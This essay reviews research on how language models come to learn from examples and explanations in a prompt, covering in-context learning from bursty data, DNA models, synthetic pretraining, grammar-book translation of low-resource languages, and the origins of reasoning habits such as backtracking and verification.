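Language models develop induction heads without anyone designing them in, because they help with prediction, so the training data must contain patterns that make them useful. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the properties of data that matter. They started with some ways text differs from the tidy data sets often used in machine learning. Words in text are bursty, meaning that a surname or technical term may occur forty times in one article and not at all in the next thousand. A few words are also extremely common, while a huge number are rare.

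To vary such properties separately, they trained transformers on images of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight characters with their labels, followed by a ninth for the model to label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could succeed by memorising it. In bursty sequences, the ninth character had appeared three times among the first eight, so a model could also succeed by copying the label it had there. To tell these two methods apart, the test used two characters absent from training and gave them the labels 0 and 1 at random, so a model could beat chance only by learning from the examples in the sequence.

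Models did better on this test when more of their training sequences were bursty. They also did better when Chan and colleagues raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, and when a character could have different labels in different sequences, as a word can have different meanings in different documents. All of these changes made memorising less useful or more difficult.

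In these experiments, models that learned well from context were bad at remembering labels from training. But a model trained on the right mixture of common and rare characters could do both, as large language models can. Chan and colleagues made the frequency of the character with rank x proportional to 1/x^α. When α was zero, every character was equally common, and the model learned from context but did not memorise. When α was high, it memorised the most common characters and lost the ability to learn from context. When α was 1, it did both well, though the best value may differ in other training set-ups. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1.

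Having many rare items helped in-context learning, but making a few items dominate did not, so uneven data do not always favour it. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) derived a related trade-off mathematically and tested it on numerical tasks. When unusual tasks are more common in pretraining, a model is better at identifying an unusual task from its prompt, but it generalises less well if training data are scarce.

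The images contained no sentences, explanations or worked examples. The experiments therefore show that text has statistical properties that encourage in-context learning. Chan and colleagues point out that much other natural data has these properties too. The type of network also matters. Two older types, which process a sequence one step at a time without attention, never beat chance after training on the same data.

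*Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) examines real text. Ordinary documents seldom list inputs with their outputs, but they often contain parallel structures, which are pairs of phrases that follow a similar template. In one medical abstract, "mortality rates again in 2015" precedes "Infant mortality in 2013". Both phrases are about mortality and end in a year, so the first is a rough example of how to complete the second.

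To find such pairs automatically, Chen and colleagues made one small adjustment to a model's weights so that it predicted the end of the first phrase better. They then checked whether it also predicted the end of the second phrase better. The strength of a pair is

log p(x | c; w′) − log p(x | c; w)

where x is the last token of the later phrase, c is the text before it, and w and w′ are the weights before and after the adjustment. If the probability of x rises from 0.10 to 0.15, for instance, the strength is log 1.5, or about 0.41.

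In the strongest pairs, they replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one, so that the template no longer predicted anything. They then further trained four GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.6 billion weights, on the damaged text. On nine tasks, from verb tenses to copying strings, the models' average advantage over chance was 51 percent lower than after further training on intact text. Randomising the same number of tokens elsewhere lowered it by only 1.5 percent.

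When Chen and colleagues trained the models on 128 examples of a task by adjusting their weights, the models from the damaged text did about as well as those from randomly noised text. The damage had specifically made them worse at picking up a task from the prompt. Damaging only parallel structures that were not repetitions still lowered the advantage over chance by 38 percent, so exact repetition was not the whole explanation. This narrower damage also made the models much worse at copying, although all the repetitions in their training text were intact.

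This is the most direct evidence that patterns in human writing support in-context learning. But the models had already been pretrained, so the experiment shows that damaged text can undo the ability, not that a model trained without parallel structures from the beginning would fail to develop it. The damage was also deliberately severe, with random words placed after similar phrases, which could train the models to stop relying on earlier examples. And the loss was proportionally smaller in the larger models. The average advantage over chance was 16.7 points instead of 34.8 in the model with 345 million weights, and 24.0 instead of 38.7 in the one with 1.6 billion, which is still far smaller than current models.

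### Models of DNA and random programs

If in-context learning depended on something specific to human writing, models trained on other kinds of sequences should lack it. Breslow and colleagues tested this with Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next nucleotide in DNA. The largest has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides. They compared Evo2 with the base models of Qwen3, a family of text models. The largest Qwen3 model in the study has 14 billion weights. The largest models in the study from each family took roughly similar amounts of computation to train.

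Both model families got the same 100 tasks, each applying a hidden rule to a string of eight bits. One rule flipped every bit and then set the first four to zero, so 01011100 became 00000011. Evo2 received the bits as two randomly chosen nucleotides, such as A for 0 and C for 1, while Qwen3 received them as two randomly chosen digits, such as 7 and 4. The prompt did not describe the task or include an arrow between input and output.

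Each doubling of the number of examples raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models got more than 40 percent of answers right, and the largest Qwen3 model got nearly 35 percent. Always giving the most common output in the prompt did not become more accurate with more examples, so the models must have been learning something about how outputs depended on inputs.

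These results don't show that DNA is better than text for teaching in-context learning. Qwen3 copied a string unchanged in only one trial out of eight, but it copies strings easily when the prompt separates the examples with arrows and line breaks. Its accuracy also rose sharply when the researchers used ordinary zeros and ones, because its training text had included work with bit strings. Evo2 was trained entirely on long sequences of a few repeated symbols, and its architecture is well suited to them. Breslow and colleagues say the results should count only as proof that in-context learning exists in Evo2, and that proof is convincing.

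The two families also did well on different rules. Qwen3 did better when the rule shifted all the bits one place to the right or depended on the majority symbol, while Evo2 did better when it copied or flipped the whole string. Breslow and colleagues suggest that Evo2 did poorly on shifts because they are rare in DNA, where inserting or deleting one letter can ruin a protein. With only eight trials per rule, comparisons on individual rules are unreliable. Still, differences like these would make sense if training on either kind of data produced the general ability but made different rules easier to infer.

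DNA may share whatever makes human text useful, because it stores the results of genetic evolution, which is itself a layer of learning. The random programs of Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich have no such history. Each consisted of 8 to 32 connected nodes, and every node computed its next value from a few others by a randomly drawn equation. At each step, the generator turned the values of eight nodes into zeros and ones and joined them into a byte. It drew a new program for every training sequence, so memorising programs was useless. To predict well, the model, which had 300 million weights, had to infer the current program from the preceding bytes.

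A byte can take 256 values, so a model that assigns them equal probability has a loss of log₂ 256 = 8 bits per byte. After this model read a million bytes of Wikipedia with its weights fixed, its loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte in the six languages. The probability it typically gave the correct next byte had risen from 1 in 256 to between 19 and 54 percent.

The model could also find structure in mathematical sequences. On a long string of zeros and ones marking which whole numbers are prime, its prediction loss fell to 0.28 bits per symbol, compared with 0.37 for a predictor based only on how primes become rarer as numbers get larger. Adding the fact that even numbers above two are never prime would lower that predictor's loss to about 0.30, so the model had apparently found something at least as useful. It learned nothing from the binary digits of π, where earlier digits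 give no usable clue to later ones.

Human text had some influence on this model. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich designed the generator to imitate general statistics of language, such as connections between distant parts of a text, and chose its training settings by how well the result transferred to natural language. But choosing settings conveys very little information. Picking the best of a thousand configurations conveys about ten bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That might be enough to specify how much long-range structure to generate, but it is hardly enough to specify a strategy such as checking one's work.

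The model learns from context more slowly than ordinary language models do. Even after a million bytes of context, or about 200,000 English words, it predicted Wikipedia less well than models pretrained on trillions of tokens of text. It needed 8,192 examples in its context to reach 97 percent accuracy at picking the larger of two numbers when one was twice the other. So training on random programs can teach a model to learn from context, but it doesn't teach the model what English speakers usually write about or what a person who lists pairs of numbers probably wants.

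### Too many patterns to memorise

Text, DNA and random programs have little subject matter in common, but they all contain more patterns than a model can easily memorise. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues explain why this might be enough for a model to develop the ability to learn from examples in a prompt. They trained transformers on three kinds of artificial task. In one, the model saw coloured balls drawn from an urn and had to predict the next ball, and each urn had its own mixture of colours.

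There are two good ways to do this. A memorising predictor keeps a record of every urn in the training data, works out which of them the current draws probably came from, and averages their predictions. This resembles the earlier account of a predictor that weighs up the procedures a writer might be following. A generalising predictor ignores the particular urns and counts. If the urn could have contained any mixture of m colours with equal probability, the best estimate is

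p(colour k) = (nₖ + 1) / (n + m)

where n is the number of draws so far and nₖ is how many of them had colour k. After five red balls in seven draws from an urn with three possible colours, the probability of red is 6/10.

The generalising predictor works on urns that were not in the training data, and it is simpler because it doesn't need a record of each urn. Models trained on few urns came to behave like the memorising predictor, while those trained on many behaved like the generalising one. At intermediate numbers, the models generalised first and then moved towards memorising as training went on, because memorising predicts the training data slightly better once the model has learned to do it. Chan and colleagues had also found that in-context learning could fade during training.

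Wurgaft and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between how well a predictor fits the data and how complex it is. They also found that the time before a model switched to memorising grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks. Extending this to text is speculative, because real documents don't come from a fixed list of urns. But if the same trade-off applies, the variety of text would push a model towards learning from context and keep it from switching to memorising. Human authors would then matter because they supply variety, which could also come from other sources.

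### Automata and logic before text

If a model can acquire the general ability from meaningless patterns, developers might be able to teach it that way first and then train on text more efficiently. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, using simulated grids of coloured cells. Each sequence of grids followed a different random rule, which set each cell's next colour based on its neighbours. Models of up to 3 billion weights trained on 164 million tokens of these sequences before ordinary pretraining. Their final perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, was up to 6 percent lower than that of models that skipped this first stage. The grid sequences also worked better as a first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of text.

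Lee and colleagues also found that a model trained on automata had 22 times as many heads that performed prefix matching as a randomly initialised one. Random initialisation is a weak baseline, and the count did not cover copying, the other half of what an induction head does. But the result shows that an important part of the circuit can form without any language. Resetting the attention layers before training on text removed more of the benefit than resetting other parts.

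Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, disputed the practical benefit. They reproduced one of the automata experiments and got a 5.4 percent improvement. But when they changed the scale of the random starting values for the token representations, the model trained only on text improved by 9 percent, and the automata no longer gave any advantage. In further experiments with a fixed amount of computation, using some of it to train on synthetic data never beat using all of it on text, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens.

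When Stern and colleagues added the synthetic stage to text training, it did help models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, about as much language as a person may learn from. The advantage disappeared by a billion tokens. They also found that models got worse at predicting the synthetic patterns as soon as text training began. Their largest models had under a billion weights, so they did not directly test the 3-billion-weight result. The findings still fit a simple explanation, that ordinary text also teaches general pattern-finding, so a model with enough text doesn't need a separate source. If so, text is enough to teach the general ability, but other data can teach it too.

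An older result supports the idea that this ability depends little on the meaning of the training text. In *What do Large Language Models Learn beyond Language?*, Madasu and Srivastava (2022) trained models on tasks such as recognising palindromes and finding the median of a list. Models pretrained on text learned most of these tasks better than models that were not. Much of the advantage remained when the words in the pretraining text were shuffled, or when the models were pretrained on computer code instead. The models learned these tasks by changing their weights, so the study is only indirect evidence about learning from a prompt.

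Training data generated from formal logic still draws on a human invention. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, generated derivations from 247 rules, including modus ponens (from "if P then Q" and "P", infer "Q") and Aristotelian syllogisms. A small model trained first on these derivations and then on about 100 billion tokens of text scored 87.4 percent on 17 tasks, which covered skills such as word forms and reading comprehension. A model trained only on text scored 77.3 percent. A model trained on sorting and set operations before text scored 76.8 percent, so artificial data did not help merely by being orderly.

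The size of the gain is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of the models with a symbolic first stage reached 80 percent, which could exclude tasks where the text-only model did best. Perplexity on ordinary text differed by only about 1 percent. Stern and colleagues did not test logic, so it is unclear whether their criticisms apply. If the gain is real, some human culture reached the models without natural language, because people worked out the rules of inference over many centuries and a program then wrote them into the symbolic training data. Unlike a model trained on random automata, a model trained this way has not learned independently of people.

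### Formats and strategies

The general ability to infer a pattern from examples fails the first test of inheritance, because it develops in models trained on no human text. In this respect it is more like associative learning, which people can do without a teacher, than like the control of variables.

Human text plausibly adds conventions for presenting and interpreting examples. Textbooks print solved problems before unsolved ones, dictionaries put a word before its definition, and programmers use arrows to connect inputs with outputs. Suppose a prompt contains two film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" and then a third without a label. A model trained on text has an advantage over one trained on DNA because it has already learned what reviews are and what the labels mean, and its training data included many pages that leave the last item in a series for the reader to complete.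 Luria's schooled villagers followed a similar convention when they answered syllogisms.

Qwen3's trouble with unfamiliar strings fits this account, since it could copy a string easily once the examples had a familiar layout. The evidence is still thin, because Breslow and colleagues mention the arrows and line breaks only as a caution about their comparison, and the GPT-2 experiments damaged many kinds of parallel phrase at once. To show that a model had inherited a particular format, researchers would have to remove that format from its pretraining text and find that the model then needed more examples to learn from prompts that used it. Familiar formats can't be strictly necessary, since a vintage model, trained only on text from before a chosen date, has written Python from examples in its prompt.

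A format also helps a model interpret the examples it gets, but that falls short of a strategy for finding out something new. Chinchilla could continue a series of worked experiments in its prompt only with the help of explanations or written reasoning, which neither a genome nor a random program contains. This suggests that general pattern-finding isn't enough for the task.

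## Can models learn from explanations as well as from examples?

Learning from explanations is a better candidate for cultural inheritance than learning from a run of examples, because explanations exist only where someone wanted another person to understand, while patterns also occur in DNA and in the output of random programs. In the odd-one-out game that Lampinen and colleagues used, a short explanation could show which feature mattered when the examples alone could not. An explanation can also give the reason for a rule, which helps a learner work out where the rule stops applying.

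People follow others' explanations and also make up their own while they study. *Analyzing Self-Explanations in Mathematics* points out that an explanation for someone else has to build on what that person knows, while an explanation to oneself builds on one's own knowledge and can be silent. Language models are much better at using explanations than at producing reliable ones, at least for unfamiliar languages.

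### How good students study a worked example

One physics textbook has a worked example in which a block hangs from a knot where three strings meet. The solution tells the reader to treat the knot as the body on which the forces act, but it doesn't say why. The reader has to work out that all three forces meet at the knot, and that they must cancel out because the knot isn't moving:

F₁ + F₂ + F₃ = 0

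A student who only memorises the steps won't know what to treat as the body when the next problem has a pulley in it.

In *Self explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989) analysed what students said while they studied examples like this. The eight students, none of whom had taken college physics, first worked through three background chapters until they could answer questions on each. They then talked aloud as they studied three worked examples on Newton's laws, and afterwards solved problems. Chi and colleagues found that the students who did better on the problems had explained far more to themselves while studying the examples. They worked out when each step would apply and connected it to the principles in the text. They were also better at noticing when they had not understood something. Chi and Bassok (1988) report in *Learning From Examples Via Self-Explanations* that noticing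 this usually led to more explaining. While solving the problems, the successful students went back to the examples to check particular points, whereas the others reread them in search of a solution they could adapt.

Psychologists call this the self-explanation effect. Eight students is a small sample, and the better students may have explained more because they already understood more. To separate cause from correlation, Bielaczyc, Pirolli and Brown (1995) identified the strategies of high-performing students and trained beginners in programming to use them. They treated self-explanation as something one person can pass on to another, which makes it a possible culturally learned learning strategy.

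More recent evidence suggests that the effect is real but depends on the learner. *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism* (Bichler, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 115 university students who solved six statistics problems, about half of them with worked examples. Raters scored how well the students used details of each problem to justify their choices. Among students with less prior knowledge or a smaller working memory, better explanations accounted for part of the benefit of worked examples. An earlier study with the same design found no such link.

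### Learning a language from one grammar book

A grammar book makes a good test for models because it contains both explanations and examples. Kalamang is a newly documented language with almost no presence on the web, so a model is very unlikely to have learned it in pretraining. Tanzer and colleagues built a benchmark, Machine Translation from One Book, in which a model translates between Kalamang and English using materials in its prompt. *Cartridges* (2025) lists these materials as a grammar, a word list and 375 sentence pairs.

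The early results looked impressive. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best system Tanzer and colleagues tried scored 45.8 when translating into Kalamang, while a person working from the same materials scored 57.0. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, later scored 59.1. These are chrF scores, which measure on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference translation.

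The grammar book also contains more than a thousand Kalamang sentences with English translations, so Gemini may have learned from these examples rather than by studying the explanations as a linguist would. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the examples from the explanations and gave each part to a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored its translations with chrF++, a version of the measure that also takes word order into account.

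| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations from the book | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Separate word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Parallel examples from the book | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The explanations make up more than four-fifths of the book, but they helped the model no more than a word list did. Some of their benefit may have come from the Kalamang words they contain. When the model translated into English, adding the explanations to the examples made no real difference.

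In the other direction, the whole book beat the examples by 3.6 points. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary. Across all their prompts, scores rose with the share of the test sentences' words that appeared in the prompt, and the whole book did no better than this trend predicted. A trend fitted to so few prompts could easily miss a modest contribution from grammar. But when the researchers tidied the examples and kept their glosses, which label the meaning and grammatical role of each part of a word, the examples alone scored 33.7, leaving very little for the explanations to add.

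The same thing happened with languages that the model had already learned a little about. Without any help, Gemini scored 26.6 when translating into Guarani, a South American language. Parallel examples from a grammar book lowered the score to 25.8, and the book's explanations lowered it to 19.3. The differences were smaller for Nepali.

Grammatical information did help with tasks that were about grammar. One task was to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a version with its words rearranged, and another was to gloss a sentence by labelling the parts of its words. The model did best on both tasks when the researchers replaced the book's long explanations with a summary of standard features, such as the usual word order, and combined it with the parallel examples. On glossing, it labelled 46.1 percent of word parts correctly, compared with 45.4 percent with examples alone and 40.1 percent with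 the whole book. A gain of less than one percentage point on 97 sentences is weak evidence that the summary helped, but the drop with the whole book suggests that the form of an explanation matters.

### Would a person have done better?

Aycock and colleagues tentatively suggest that models and people learn translation differently, since people usually benefit from examples that come with explanations. Testing this requires comparing models with a person who has learned from the same kind of book. Shaw and colleagues asked a linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri, a language with nearly ten million speakers but little digital text, to translate 102 English sentences into it using a dictionary and a 373-page grammar.

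The linguist glossed each English sentence, looked up the words, found the relevant sections of the grammar and revised the translation. A model that used the explanations as the book's author intended would do much the same. The linguist's translations scored 19.3 on chrF. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 17.7 with the dictionary and the whole grammar, and 19.2 with the dictionary and only the grammar's parallel sentences. Kanuri speakers then translated the results back into English, and a reader compared them with translations by native speakers. The linguist and the model with parallel sentences were too close to separate on this measure of accuracy too.

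Although one linguist can't represent all human learners, the result weakens the argument that models failed to learn something people would have learned from the same pages. Linguists write reference grammars to describe a language to other linguists, and a learner may need a different kind of explanation. The linguist also took far more steps than a model giving a single answer, so similar scores don't show that they used the book in similar ways.

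Shaw and colleagues also repeated the Kalamang test with GPT-4.1, which scored 17.4 with no materials, 44.7 with the grammar, 56.7 with parallel sentences and 58.2 with both. They also describe a larger study that tested GPT-4 Turbo with grammar books for 16 languages. In all but three cases, the model translated better with only the dictionary and the book's parallel sentences than with the full book.

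### Explaining each sentence

The obvious remedy is to give the model only the explanations it needs. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) tried this with Manchu, using a program to identify each sentence's grammatical features and select matching excerpts from a grammar book. Explanations seemed useful for some sentences. But *Reasoning over Grammar* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes this line of work, reports that grammatical information brought no overall improvement and that asking the model to reason step by step made its translations worse.

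Pei and colleagues also showed models how the rules applied. They used Xibe, a relative of Manchu with about 30,000 speakers, and Chintang, a language of Nepal with about 5,000. The baseline prompt contained dictionary entries and every grammar rule relevant to the sentence. In the other condition, a program arranged the rules into a worked analysis, which explained how small groups of words fitted together and then combined them until it reached the whole sentence. The analysis left blanks for the meanings of words and phrases, which the model had to fill in as it went.

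This helped every model tested except the smallest, which had mixed results. Another model rated the translations out of 100 by comparing them with reference translations. The average rating for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights, rose from 43 to 65 on Chintang and from 60 to 63 on Xibe.

Pei and colleagues describe the two prompts as containing the same linguistic information, but the worked analysis also showed which words depended on which. The program took these dependencies from annotations that already gave the correct structure of each sentence, so some of the gain must have come from having the analysis done in advance. The experiment can still test learning from explanations, because teachers also do part of the analysis for their students. But it shows only that the models could use a good explanation of a particular sentence, which is easier than applying a general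 rule to a sentence that nobody has analysed.

Producing the explanation was much harder. The researchers trained the smaller models on finished analyses to teach them to write their own. After a few hundred steps, the models reproduced the format well but often got the sentence's structure wrong or chose the wrong meaning of a word. Qwen3-8B's rating on Chintang was 24 before training, 26 after training on the analyses, and 46 when the prompt supplied a correct analysis instead. Reinforcement learning changed little, though Pei and colleagues could run only a few attempts per sentence.

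These results fit a broader pattern in which explanations help more when someone has put them into a form a model can apply directly. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) describes a system that did well after experts turned grammar rules into code by hand. The question remains open for the strongest models of late 2026, because GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and the models Pei and colleagues tested are far smaller than the leading systems. A stronger model might well produce an accurate analysis of a Chintang sentence from the rules alone.

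### Copying an example or combining definitions

Translation scores can't show how a model arrived at its answer. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which two ways of using a prompt lead to different answers. Suppose a prompt introduces an invented language where words take two endings, the first for age and the second for number. It defines -sa as "old", -fen as "new", -ku as "one" and -dor as "many". It then gives three examples:

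- old one blick = blick-sa-ku
- old many dax = dax-sa-dor
- new one toma = toma-fen-ku

Now the model has to translate "new many wug". It could reach at least three answers:

- **wug-fen-ku**, by copying both endings from the example that is also "new"
- **wug-fen-dor**, by combining the definitions of "new" and "many"
- **new wugs**, by ignoring the prompt and using its prior knowledge of English

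Only the second answer is right. A model would be less likely to copy if the prompt lacked the "new one" example, and copying would give the right answer if the prompt asked for "old many". Ordinary tests of in-context learning can therefore hide the difference.

Yang and colleagues compared the first two kinds of answer. Their prompts gave the definitions as short entries, more like a glossary than a teacher's explanation, and used new words and endings each time. They measured a model's preference for copying as

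P(copy) = p(copied answer) / (p(copied answer) + p(correct answer))

If a model gives the copied answer a probability of 0.02 and the correct answer 0.06, for instance, P(copy) is 0.25.

Six of the 17 models had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight were at or below 0.30, and three fell in between. Five of the six copiers belong to Pythia, a family of models released for research in 2023, and the sixth is the smallest version of Qwen2.5. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Pythia-12B had a P(copy) of 0.80 and Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many weights, had 0.09. Qwen3-8B almost never preferred the copied answer and wrote the correct one unaided on 93 percent of prompts. No model had more than 13 billion weights, so the finding that about a third of them copied is weak evidence about current large models.

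The researchers also blocked parts of the prompt from directly influencing the answer. In the copiers they tested this way, blocking the ending in the closest example generally mattered more than blocking the word for the requested number. In the models that combined the definitions, the requested number mattered much more. Changing the requested number could still redirect the copiers to a combination the prompt had already shown, so they were using the question to some extent, but they seldom built the missing combination. A working induction head can help a model repeat an earlier form, but the missing combination never occurs in the prompt.

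The ability develops gradually during training. The developers of OLMo-2-7B released copies of the model from different stages of training. In these copies, the requested number began to influence the model more than the closest example did somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens. The model did not beat chance at choosing among four possible answers until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it took about 3.6 trillion to write the correct form unaided on 15 percent of prompts. Eleven of sixteen other training runs never got reliably above chance.

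Yang and colleagues then looked for the kind of text that produces this change. They continued training a copying model with 1.7 billion weights on a billion tokens that included real passages in which a writer defines a term and later uses it. The model still copied. But when they replaced 3 percent of the training text with artificial documents that defined endings and then answered questions about them, P(copy) fell from 0.82 to nearly zero within 50 million tokens. Penalising a smaller model's attention to the closest example was not enough to make it produce the correct form.

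A billion tokens is little compared with ordinary pretraining, so natural definitions might still have an effect over a longer period. But the contrast suggests that models benefit more from text in which someone has to use a definition than from text that only contains one. Textbook exercises have this structure. The researchers had a language model rewrite real documents as exercises, and training on these exercises improved a model's accuracy at sorting questions by type by 17.6 percentage points when the prompt gave the categories made-up names. The same training did not improve accuracy on the task with invented endings. The model had apparently learned to follow definitions of labels, but not to combine definitions of word endings.

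### Do the models learn anything new?

The models that combine the endings correctly pass a narrow version of the second test of inheritance, which is whether a model uses an inherited way of learning to learn something new. The form they produce doesn't appear in the prompt, and they can't have memorised it because the endings change every time.

This still doesn't show that they have learned a strategy specific to explanations. Hosseini and colleagues placed 36 common words on an invisible six-by-six grid and gave Gemma 2, a model with 27 billion weights, a long list of words produced by moving at random between neighbours. Late in the list, the model had learned to favour neighbours over other words, and it did almost as well on new five-word routes as on routes that had appeared earlier. The prompt contained no explanation of the grid, so a model can combine information from across a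 prompt without one. Following definitions may draw on this general ability.

Translation gives a more useful kind of new knowledge, since a person might want to understand a Chintang sentence. The models passed this test when their prompts included a worked analysis, though human annotations had supplied much of it. For Kalamang, the models' success came mostly from the parallel examples. Chinchilla's success in the odd-one-out game is in some ways better evidence, because the model had to find the answer by experiment.

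There is less evidence that models can explain an unfamiliar example to themselves, as Chi's successful students did. The models that Pei and colleagues trained fail the second test in much the same way as the earlier copies of ChatGPT, because they learned how an analysis should look without becoming reliable at analysing sentences. The successful students also made mistakes, but they were better at noticing when they had not understood a step, which usually led them to explain it again.

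## Where do models' step-by-step reasoning habits come from?

Current models often recheck a step, as the successful physics students did. In its chain of thought for a hard problem, a model may write something like "Wait, let me double-check" and then correct a mistake. The evidence indicates that this habit comes mainly from training text rather than from rewards for correct answers. The human influence often reaches a model indirectly, through worked solutions written by other models.

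### Four habits on one puzzle

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) examines four habits of skilled human problem-solvers that are easy to recognise in a model's text. All four can appear in the number game Countdown, where a player might have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, using each number exactly once.

She soon finds that 25 + 3 + 4 = 32. Before announcing it, she checks the rules and realises she hasn't used the 30. This is **verification**, checking a result against what the problem requires. She can't see how to fit the 30 in, so she gives up on adding and starts again. This is **backtracking**, abandoning an approach that isn't working.

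Next she starts from the target. Since 32 is 8 × 4, she could finish by multiplying by 4, as long as the other three numbers make 8. Working from the goal to what would have to come before it is **backward chaining**. She now has a smaller problem, making 8 from 25, 30 and 3, and choosing an intermediate step like this is **subgoal setting**. She sees that 30 − 25 is 5 and that adding 3 makes 8:

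(30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32

Someone who played Countdown alone for long enough might come up with all four habits, because they help in the game. So to find out whether a model inherited them, researchers have to examine or change its training data.

### Why Qwen learned more than Llama

Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown puzzles with identical reinforcement learning. Each model has about 3 billion weights, and both scored low at first. After about 30 steps of training, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. After 250 steps, when training ended, Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 percent.

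The models differed before this training began. When GPT-4o-mini counted the four habits in their answers, Qwen showed each of them much more often than Llama. Even a Llama model with 70 billion weights did little backtracking.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally. In these runs, the model made four attempts at each puzzle. A model that backtracks in one attempt out of ten has a 34 percent chance of backtracking in at least one of the four, and a reward could then reinforce it. If it backtracks in one attempt out of a thousand, the chance is 0.4 percent.

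To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers taught them to Llama before reinforcement learning. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, solve 1,200 puzzles in prescribed ways, for example by backtracking without checking answers or setting subgoals. They trained Llama on 1,000 of these solutions and then gave it the same reinforcement learning as before. This time, Llama did as well as Qwen or better.

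When the examples contained meaningless filler of the same length, Llama ended up at only about 30 to 35 percent. This suggests that it didn't improve simply by learning to write more before answering, which gives a model more computation. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones, provided that they showed the habits, so Llama probably didn't improve by learning better arithmetic from Claude either.

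The wrong solutions could hardly have taught Llama how to get the right answers, so it must have gained something from the way of working they showed. That way of working then helped it learn more from the same rewards, and in this sense the habits were learning strategies. This experiment can't be used to rank the four habits, however, because every set of examples with any of them included backtracking.

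Claude's solutions were all about Countdown and differed greatly from ordinary text, so Gandhi and colleagues turned to OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. A larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B, separated pages that showed the habits from pages that mostly didn't. It then rewrote each page as a question, a train of thought and an answer, which produced two sets of 8.3 million tokens. Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning after further pretraining on the set rich in the habits, but only a little after further pretraining on the other set.

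The rewriting model, Qwen-2.5-32B, may have added some of the checking and backtracking itself, so these habits may not have come only from the people who wrote the pages. The researchers told the model to make sure that the rewritten thoughts in the first set showed the habits, but gave no such instruction for the second. The original pages probably contained little checking or backtracking, since both were infrequent in a sample of 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and a similar collection. We would expect this if most writers delete their false starts before they publish.

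A model wrote the examples in the first experiment, and another model reworked the text in the second. Together, the experiments are good evidence that models can learn these habits from text. They don't show that Llama could have learned them from text as people wrote it, or explain how Qwen got them.

### Documents that show a procedure

An older study connects models' reasoning more directly to particular documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the pretraining documents that had most affected the answers of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They used influence functions, which estimate how an answer's probability would change if a document counted slightly more in training:

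influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L(x, θ) is the loss on document x, and f is the log-probability of the answer. ∇ marks how L and f change as the weights change. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which accounts for how sharply the loss on the rest of the data rises when the weights change. A document has a large positive influence if training on it moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more probable.

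Ruis and colleagues estimated how much each of 5 million documents influenced two models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The 500 most influential documents included one that contained the answer for 55 percent of the factual questions in the smaller model and 30 percent in the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7 percent and zero. Many of the intermediate results occurred elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but the documents containing them had little influence.

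The influential documents for mathematical questions often showed how to do the calculation. Some questions asked for the slope of the line through two points. For every one of these, the larger model's top 100 documents included at least one that gave the method as code or as a formula:

slope = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to other slope questions with different numbers, but answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. The models had apparently learned a method from demonstrations and applied it to new numbers.

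These were 2024 models answering school-level questions, and the researchers could search only a sample of the training data. The procedures were also narrow. Someone can know the formula for a slope without habitually checking her answers, so the findings are evidence that models acquire procedures from documents, but only weak evidence about the four habits.

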